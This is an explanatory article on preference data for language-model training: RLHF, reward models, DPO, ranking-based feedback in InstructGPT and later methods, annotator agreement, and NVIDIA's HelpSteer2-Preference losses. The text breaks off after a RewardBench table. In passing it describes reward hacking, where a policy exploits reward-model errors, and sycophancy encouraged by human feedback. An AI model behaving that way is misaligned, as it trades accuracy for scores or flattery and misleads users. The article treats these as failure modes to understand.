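# Diverse, fine-grained and ranking-based human feedback: what each property adds to preference data

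## Preference data and the three properties

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these records and train their models on them to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Collections differ in three properties: ranking, granularity and diversity. Ranking concerns whether people compare answers or score them one at a time. Granularity is the amount of detail in each judgment. Some collections contain only the name of the winner, while others also show how large the difference was or which sentence was wrong. Diversity is the range of people and models involved, which can run from a small group of contractors judging a single model's output to people in many countries judging many models. The usefulness of each property depends on how the judgments are used.

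### Why developers train on human judgments

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on model training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with more quiz questions, because that is what usually comes next in its training text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

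The natural way to start is by imitation, where people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, is still standard, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, describes its limits. Imitation rewards a model for matching human text, and the measure of that match does not distinguish an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym. The model also learns to copy bad examples along with good ones.

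Could developers write down a formula for a good summary instead, and train the model to score well on it? The existing formulas are poor. The usual one for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, and earlier studies had found that it tracks human opinion badly. So Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries and trained on the comparisons. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation reached 43%. (Part of the gain from human feedback was length: the trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this took about five points off their lead over the references.)

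Learning from human comparisons predates its use on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that a person can recognize but cannot demonstrate. For example, it is hard to steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, and it is unclear what formula would reward one, but a person can easily watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot the backflip. They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning.

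*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. It also notes that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking the answer is as hard as finding it unless the answer comes with an explanation.

Judging answers is still not easy, however. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people who evaluated machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Human judges can also favor the wrong answers, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, where a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. The discussion of better preference data below assumes that annotators, the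 people who judge the answers, can see what is good about them.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

The standard method for using these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer gives a prompt to a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and samples two answers. An annotator marks the better one. The developer collects many such comparisons; Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832.

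Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people could supply, so the developer next trains a reward model to stand in for the annotators. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the answer's score, instead of a next-token prediction.

But the annotators gave no numbers. They only picked winners. The bridge between winners and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

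P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the scores to the data, the developer needs a measure of how badly the reward model predicted each judgment. This is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

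loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

With scores of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers A and 1.31 if the annotator prefers B. A more confident model has a slightly lower loss when it is right and a much higher loss when it is wrong. With scores of 3 and 0, the two losses are 0.05 and 3.05. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, which widens the score gap in favor of the preferred answer in each pair. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. With scores of 1 and 0, where the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, the adjustment is proportional to 0.27 if the annotator chooses A and to 0.73 if the annotator chooses B.

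This formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101 and 100 mean the same as 1 and 0, and a score on its own has no meaning. It also assumes that errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. People slip even on obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in their version that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time.

The reward model can now score as many answers as training requires, and these scores are used to train the language model, called the policy. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes the policy's high-scoring answers more probable. PPO also clips each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one step.

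Many small updates can still move the policy far from the model it started as, so developers also subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts. The reward model was trained only on certain kinds of answers, and its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those. A policy trained to maximize the scores will find answers that are scored too high, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the results as repetitive, wordy or overdone answers that score well but that people dislike.

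There is also a route without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal just described, a high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward, the best possible policy under this goal has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer y, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

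r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting model. The constant is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models assign, so the developer can train the policy on the comparisons directly. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

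Suppose training has doubled the probability that the policy gives the preferred answer and halved the probability that it gives the other. With β at 0.1, the implied difference in reward is 0.14, the implied chance of the annotator's choice is 53%, and the loss is 0.63, so further training can still lower the loss substantially. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO, and much simpler to run. But DPO relies on the same formula as RLHF and the same kind of data, pairs of answers with one marked as preferred.

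### What one comparison leaves out

Suppose a user asks for an account of the fall of the Berlin Wall for a ten-year-old. Answer A is accurate but rather dry, while answer B is lively but gives the year as 1991 instead of 1989. An annotator picks A. The dataset records only the prompt, the two answers and the fact that A won, so much of what the annotator knew is lost.

First, the line does not show how much better A was. The loss is the same whether A was slightly better or far better. The reward model can learn about strength only indirectly, from how consistently people choose. If they prefer one kind of answer to another 73% of the time, the gap between the scores settles near 1. But consistency doesn't always match strength. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* gives an example in which one type of action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. A second type is worth 10, but the evaluator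 notices this in only 40% of cases and otherwise values it at 0. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, even though the second is worth 4 on average by the evaluator's own estimates.

The line also doesn't show which part of B was at fault. The judgment covers the whole answer, although one wrong year decided it. From this record alone, a reward model could just as easily learn that history written for children should be dry. Enough varied examples should correct the mistake, but each label carries little information, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that reward models trained on pairwise comparisons are prone to attributing a preference to an unrelated feature.

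The preference label also doesn't record how A was better. A was more accurate than B but had a worse tone, and the label doesn't show how the annotator weighed one against the other.

A history teacher and a ten-year-old might well disagree about these two answers. The basic Bradley–Terry setup gives each answer one score, as if all annotators shared the same taste, and treats any disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) names it as the first problem with RLHF.

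Finally, choosing A over B shows only that the annotator judged A to be better, and A may still be a poor answer. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. The choice also cannot reveal that the annotator would have preferred something neither answer offered, such as a short story told by a child in Berlin.

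### Ranking, granularity and diversity

In ranking-based feedback, annotators judge answers against each other. In the narrow sense, a ranking orders three or more answers to one prompt from best to worst, while a comparison involves only two. The alternative is a rating, which scores a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A rating shows whether an answer is good, not only whether it beats another, but annotators have to decide for themselves what each score means. One annotator may give a 3 to an answer that another gives a 4, and the same person's scale may shift over an afternoon. Comparisons don't need such a scale because annotators judge the two answers against each other. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative judgments and keep any ratings as additional information.

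Longer rankings address part of the last gap, "better than what else", because they compare each answer with several others. The Plackett–Luce model, which Rafailov and colleagues show is compatible with DPO, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 67% and the second 73%, so the probability of that exact order is 49%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that rankings can provide more information than single comparisons but put a higher mental load on the annotator.

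Granularity is how much detail a judgment carries. The word covers three different things, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others:

- **Strength** is how much better the preferred answer is. An annotator might choose among "A is much better", "A is better", "tie", and the same two options for B.
- **Location** is which part of the answer the judgment concerns. The annotator might mark a span, meaning a stretch of text such as the wrong year, or judge a solution step by step.
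- **The quality judged** is the respect in which an answer is good or bad. The annotator might give separate verdicts on accuracy and tone.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and made a similar separation. Their scheme has nine dimensions, including how fine-grained the values people give can be, the size of the unit being judged (from a single word to an entire task), and whether feedback concerns a whole instance or one feature of it.

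Finer detail makes learning easier in principle, because the feedback specifies what the annotator was reacting to, but it is tedious to provide. Developers also do not always use the detail they collect. Lambert describes early RLHF work in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced every mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

One of the two kinds of diversity is diversity among annotators. It can show whose preferences the data represent, but only if the dataset records who made each judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites a proof that a mixture of different people's reward functions cannot be recovered from binary preferences without further context. For example, if two groups have opposite tastes and their choices are pooled anonymously, the data look like the choices of a single undecided group.

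Diversity of candidate answers means variety in the answers people choose between. Liu and colleagues consider a simple reward model that scores an answer by adding up its weighted features, and they work out how much each comparison adds to the estimate of the weights. The amount is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins, multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two answers' features. Comparing two near-identical answers therefore adds almost nothing, however carefully someone does it. If no pair in the dataset differs in formality, for example, no number of comparisons will show how much people care about it. Comparisons with an obvious winner also add little, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an even match to about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time.

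Lambert reports that RLHF works best when the candidate answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, since these are the answers the reward model will have to score. This makes diversity harder to achieve, because answers from one family of models tend to resemble each other. A developer who wants variety has to get it from another source or make the model produce more varied answers.

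### Measuring agreement between annotators

When several people judge the same answers, we can measure how often they agree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* reports that in three influential RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers in 63% to 77% of cases. The researchers' choices are themselves an imperfect standard. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other's 73% of the time.

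Such percentages flatter the annotators, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each picks the first answer 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. They would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Now suppose each picks the first answer 80 times, perhaps because it usually comes from a stronger model, and they again agree on 70 pairs. They would now agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, so kappa falls to 0.06, barely above chance. Variants of kappa handle more than two annotators or give partial credit for near misses on a scale.

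If both answers were equally likely to win in the projects above, their agreement rates of 63% to 77% would correspond to kappas of 0.26 to 0.54. Whether that is bad depends on the cause. Kappa can be low because annotators are tired or careless, or because attentive annotators want different things, and the number alone can't distinguish the two. Filtering out disagreement is the remedy in the first case, but in the second it would remove the differences in preference that a diverse dataset is meant to capture.

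### Human preference data in 2026

The pipeline above was the whole of post-training when OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022, but it is now only one part. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes added a stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks in 2024, this kind of training became the main part of post-training in 2025 with reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

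Automatic checks work where a program can determine whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running tests on a piece of code. They need no annotator, and the reward is much less noisy. But a program cannot check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. Liu and colleagues conclude that such rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it, because they don't capture helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Lambert observes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that even reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

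*JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference data and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for answers that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to mark an answer. It amounts to the third kind of granularity, with the qualities specified in advance. In either case, the judge may be another AI model, which is much cheaper than a person. *Who's in Charge?* still describes human feedback as central to post-training, now alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave.

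Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences for model training. Public evidence about what ranking, granularity and diversity add therefore comes from a few datasets and experiments, several of them older than the models now in use.

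## Ranking several answers at once: InstructGPT

To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers had annotators rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, then split each ranking into pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and collecting those as separate pairs would mean reading twelve answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, which would otherwise mean reading 72.

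### How OpenAI collected and used the rankings

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, and about 96% were in English. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. Each prompt yielded six to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million, minus any ties.

Annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and noted specific problems, such as violent content or a failure to follow the instruction. Then they ranked all the answers. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. For training, OpenAI dropped the ties and used only the ranking.

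A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The reward model's loss is the average of the usual log loss over all of them:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log P(higher-ranked answer beats lower-ranked answer)

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability. Suppose the reward model gives four answers, A to D, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the annotator ranks them in that order. Three pairs differ in score by 1 and have a loss of 0.31 each, two differ by 2 and have a loss of 0.13 each, and A and D differ by 3 and have a loss of 0.05. The average loss is 0.21. If the annotator had ranked B ahead of A, only that pair's loss would change, from 0.31 to 1.31, and the average would rise to 0.37. Because the loss is an average, a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four, although it contains six times as many pairs.

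OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model then overfitted in a single pass through the data, which means it fitted the training examples too closely and became less accurate on new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling it can drive eight separate updates to the model. This is much like training on the same answer eight times, and the reward model overfitted when it was trained on the same data more than once. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. This made the reward model clearly more accurate on new comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model could score each of the nine answers once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

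### The annotators and the result

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Among the 19 who answered a demographic survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligned the model with the preferences of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and they make no claim about human values in general.

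These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if either answer was equally likely to win. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the agreement does not seem to come from the screening test selecting like-minded people. OpenAI collected only one annotator's judgment for most comparisons, so the training data do not show where others would have disagreed.

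The reward models came close to the same limit. OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on.

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred it about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning. This last figure is the most relevant here, because both models had learned from human-written answers and only InstructGPT had also learned from rankings. But it measures the value of having preference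 data at all, not whether pairs taken from rankings are better than pairs collected one at a time.

### Why annotators don't need a shared scale

The annotators had already rated every answer from 1 to 7, but they were also asked to rank the answers. The reason goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, whom Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, credit with the model of choice behind these methods. In "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which no instrument exists. He assumed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. How often one item is picked over another then shows how far apart they are, so the person never has to give a number.

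Suppose one annotator rates four answers 7, 6, 4 and 2, while a stricter colleague rates the same answers 4, 3, 2 and 1. A score of 4 means "third best" to the first annotator and "best" to the second, so pooling their ratings mixes up strictness with quality. Their rankings are identical, although rankings do not remove differences in taste. NVIDIA later tested ratings against comparisons directly, with HelpSteer2-Preference.

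Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a bell curve. If they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, which resembles a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact chance that one answer beats another.

### How much information a ranking contains

In the earlier example, a ten-year-old wants to know about the fall of the Berlin Wall. Answer A is accurate but dry, and B is lively but gets the year wrong. We can add C, which is accurate but written for historians, and D, which is about the Great Wall of China. The annotator ranks them A, B, C, D.

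Ranking four answers in the order A, B, C, D gives six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. These pairs carry less information than six unrelated yes-or-no questions, which could provide up to 6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes. Once we know that A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Only 24 of the 64 ways to fill in six winners form a consistent order, so the ranking contains at most log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits.

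| Answers ranked | Pairs | Most information (bits) | Bits per pair | Bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 0.59 | 1.76 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 0.51 | 2.05 |

Whether ranking is efficient therefore depends on whether we count pairs or answers read. Each pair from a long ranking adds less information than a pair collected separately, so a dataset of a million such pairs contains less than its size suggests. But ranking yields more information per answer read, and reading is most of the annotator's work.

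These figures are upper limits, which a ranking reaches only if every order was equally likely beforehand. Anyone could have guessed that D would come last, which leaves six possible orders of the other three, or 2.6 bits. The figures also don't measure the quality of a ranking, since an annotator who shuffled the answers at random would reach the same limits.

### The Plackett–Luce formula

Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores these dependencies. The Plackett–Luce model respects them, because it gives a probability for the whole order at once. In full, the formula is:

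P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K in that order) = ∏ e^(r(yᵢ)) / (e^(r(yᵢ)) + e^(r(yᵢ₊₁)) + … + e^(r(y_K))), for i = 1 to K − 1

For our four answers, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, A comes first with a probability of 0.64. B comes first among the remaining three with a probability of 0.67, and C beats D with a probability of 0.73. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.31 for the order A, B, C, D. So even an annotator whose tastes match the scores perfectly would give a different order more than two-thirds of the time, usually by swapping neighbors. The reverse order has a probability of less than 0.1%.

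If we treat the six pairs as independent and multiply their probabilities, we get 0.29 instead. The two numbers are close, but the second calculation gives some probability to impossible results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds of preferring one answer to another do not depend on what else is on the list, which may not be true of people. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a dry answer and a lively one. If we add a near-copy of the lively answer, the formula gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of coming first. But the annotators who liked the dry answer have no reason to change their minds, so it should still come first about half the time.

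### Whole rankings against split pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare training on whole rankings with training on the pairs within them. They analyze a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, and assume that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. Under these assumptions, both methods arrive at the correct weights given enough data, which supports OpenAI's decision to split its rankings into pairs. But with a large number of rankings, training on them whole gives more precise estimates from the same data.

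They confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of either four or nine answers. Fitting whole rankings gave the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers. However, the simulated annotators were built to follow Plackett–Luce, so this is the most favorable test for the method that assumes it.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, tried whole rankings on a real language model, LLaMA-7B. Their method, PRO, skips the reward model, as DPO does, and trains the policy directly with a loss of the Plackett–Luce form. It also adds a term for imitating the best answer. They started from an existing dataset of human comparisons and lengthened each pair to a ranking of three by adding an answer from another model, either Alpaca or the stronger ChatGPT. A reward model put the longer lists in order. A different reward model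 then scored the trained policies:

| Training data | Imitating the best answer | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Plus one Alpaca answer | 57.7 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Plus one ChatGPT answer | 63.8 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that longer rankings generally give better results. Scores do rise for every method, but they rise most for imitation, which uses only the top answer, so much of the improvement must come from having a better answer to copy. PRO's lead over DPO also doesn't grow steadily with ranking length. It was 2.6 points on plain pairs and disappeared when the third answer came from Alpaca.

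They also tested how much the lower ranks matter by keeping only the first step of the loss, which compares the best answer with all the others. PRO's score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 with the Alpaca answers and from 68.0 to 67.8 with the ChatGPT answers. This suggests that knowing which answer is best gives nearly all of the benefit, although each list had only three answers, so the change removed just one comparison.

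They also extended the rankings to five answers. After the first added answer, more from Alpaca helped little, while more from ChatGPT kept helping. In rankings of four, adding one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. So variety among the candidate answers can matter more than their average quality.

### List-based training in 2025 and 2026

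Newer work has mostly looked for better ways to learn from a list. Tang and Feng point out that many academic studies score several answers, then keep only the best and the worst and discard the rest. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, can use a full ranking, a choice of the single best answer, or an ordered list of the top few. The last two require less from annotators but provide less information. With four answers, picking the best gives at most 2 bits of information, naming the top two in order gives at most 3.6, and ranking all four gives at most 4.6.

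They tested the framework on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and report that it consistently beat competing methods, including on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests of chat models. The version they highlight replaces Plackett–Luce with a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central ranking. This version also did well when trained on ordinary pairs, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the Mallows model and doesn't require ranked lists.

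*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) compares its list-based method with DPO on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The list-based method averages 46.2% over six benchmarks, against 43.7% for DPO. But it also mixes several kinds of preference, so the lists may not account for the whole gain. The benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are a poor guide to whether people like the answers.

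In the most recent of these studies, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue, like Zhu and colleagues, that splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information. They propose a loss that gives more weight to high ranks and to answers that are far apart in the order. With four answers, the contrast between best and worst gets a quarter of the total weight, compared with a sixth in InstructGPT's average. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the two best versions of this loss consistently outperformed both Plackett–Luce and Mallows training. All of these methods learned from whole rankings, so the result is about how to use rankings.

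In the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Haldar and colleagues, a reward model rather than a person scored the answers, and a program sorted them into ranked lists. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024), whose list-based method also beat pairwise ones, used a reward model too, and it acknowledges that the model's scores may not match human preferences. Unlike an annotator, a reward model doesn't make errors because it is tired or has lost track of earlier answers. Haldar and colleagues also kept only those rankings in which neighboring answers had clearly different scores. Their results are evidence that a policy can learn more from a clean list than from part of one. These experiments don't test whether annotators can produce lists that clean.

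### The limits of an order

Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to compare more than a small number of items, including a recommendation to stop at seven. OpenAI's longest lists had more than seven answers. The work increases quickly with the length of the list, because annotators have to place each new answer among all the earlier ones. When OpenAI surveyed its annotators, about a third agreed that the work was repetitive, though nearly all of them enjoyed it.

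A second difficulty is that some answers are equally good. If annotators must give a strict order, they will order these answers more or less at random, and the loss will treat the result as a real preference. OpenAI avoided this by allowing ties, but it dropped the ties from training and so lost useful evidence that two answers should have similar scores. Song and colleagues instead penalized a lower-ranked answer less when a reward model scored it close to the better one. This made little difference. Removing it lowered PRO's score by 0.3 points on the original pairs and on the Alpaca lists, and raised it by 0.4 on the ChatGPT lists.

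Like a single comparison, a ranking doesn't show whether even the best answer is good. OpenAI shifted all the reward model's scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero. This reference point makes the scores easier to read, but it can't supply the information missing from the rankings. OpenAI had that information in its ratings from 1 to 7, which it used to evaluate its models instead of to train the reward model.

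### Formats in use today

Most developers who collect human preferences have people compare two answers at a time. Liu and colleagues treat this pairwise comparison as the standard form of feedback, and Haldar and colleagues describe ranked feedback as little explored in practice. According to Lambert, annotators most often mark their preference between answers on a graded scale. A five-point scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale makes annotators choose even when the answers are nearly equal. Arena, a public website where people compare models, also allows ties.

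Developers still use lists where choosing is quick. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures for each prompt, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind train on which one the user selects. Chat applications often ask only for a two-value rating of a single answer, a thumbs up or thumbs down.

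## Ratings, comparisons and preference strength: HelpSteer2-Preference

Graded comparisons are common. To test fairly whether comparisons train a reward model better than separate ratings do, and whether knowing the strength of each preference helps, researchers need people to judge the same answers in both ways. Otherwise, different prompts or more careful annotators could explain a difference in results. NVIDIA released the first public dataset suited to this test in 2024.

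### The same answers, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. They first rated each answer on a five-point scale for five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short explanation. They could reject both answers if both were very bad but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for small differences. The researchers then combined several annotators' judgments of each pair and dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed, which left 7,118 pairs.

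The guidelines define each strength by the kind of difference between the answers. "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting and for matters of taste, when the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" is for cases where one answer is correct and the other isn't. In the Berlin Wall example, answer B gives the wrong year, so A is much better.

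The comparisons showed differences that the ratings did not. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both be rated mostly helpful without being equally good.

However, part of this figure may come from the guidelines, which told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. Several people could therefore pick the same winner without thinking it much better. Annotators also preferred the second answer a little more often than the first (41.6% of pairs against 36.5%). They may have favored what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

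The two kinds of judgment agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But the same people gave both, with the ratings first, so they may have kept their comparisons consistent with the ratings they had just given.

### Three losses for one comparison

A reward model can learn directly from ratings by predicting each answer's rating. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting 2.4 for an answer rated 3 gives a loss of 0.36. Training on comparisons requires the Bradley–Terry loss or a variant that includes preference strength.

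Write d for the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and m for the strength: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the three losses that Wang and colleagues tested are:

regular loss = −log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

Suppose annotators judge A much better than B, so m is 3. The losses then depend on the scores that the reward model gives the two answers:

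| Loss | A ahead by 1 | A ahead by 3 | B ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.69 | 4.02 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.15 | 3.94 |

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models, pushes the reward model toward a score gap at least as large as the stated preference strength. If A is preferred with a strength of 3 and the model puts A ahead by only 1, it has ranked the pair correctly, but its margin loss is 2.13. That is more than the regular loss for wrongly putting B ahead by 1. Wang and colleagues warn that such high losses could push a model away from correct predictions.

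HelpSteer2-Preference proposes a scaled loss, which multiplies the regular loss by the preference strength. For a pair marked "much better", this is the same as showing the model the pair three times. Clear preferences count for more, but the loss doesn't specify how large the gap between the two responses' rewards should be.

Scaling the loss can also change which answer scores higher. Suppose that across many similar pairs, 70% of judgments rate a dry answer slightly better and 30% rate a lively one much better. With the regular loss, the dry answer ends up scoring 0.85 higher. With the scaled loss, the dry answer has a weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the lively one 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the lively answer ends up scoring 0.25 higher. Letting the minority outweigh the majority is sensible only if both groups mean the same thing by "slightly" and "much".

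### Results on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained their reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. Each of its 2,985 tasks pairs a better answer with a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The overall score is the average of the scores for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The hard chat tasks, which pair a great answer with a good one, are the closest to what NVIDIA's annotators were doing.

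| Training data and loss | Overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Comparisons, regular loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with regular loss | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 | 83.8 |
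| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

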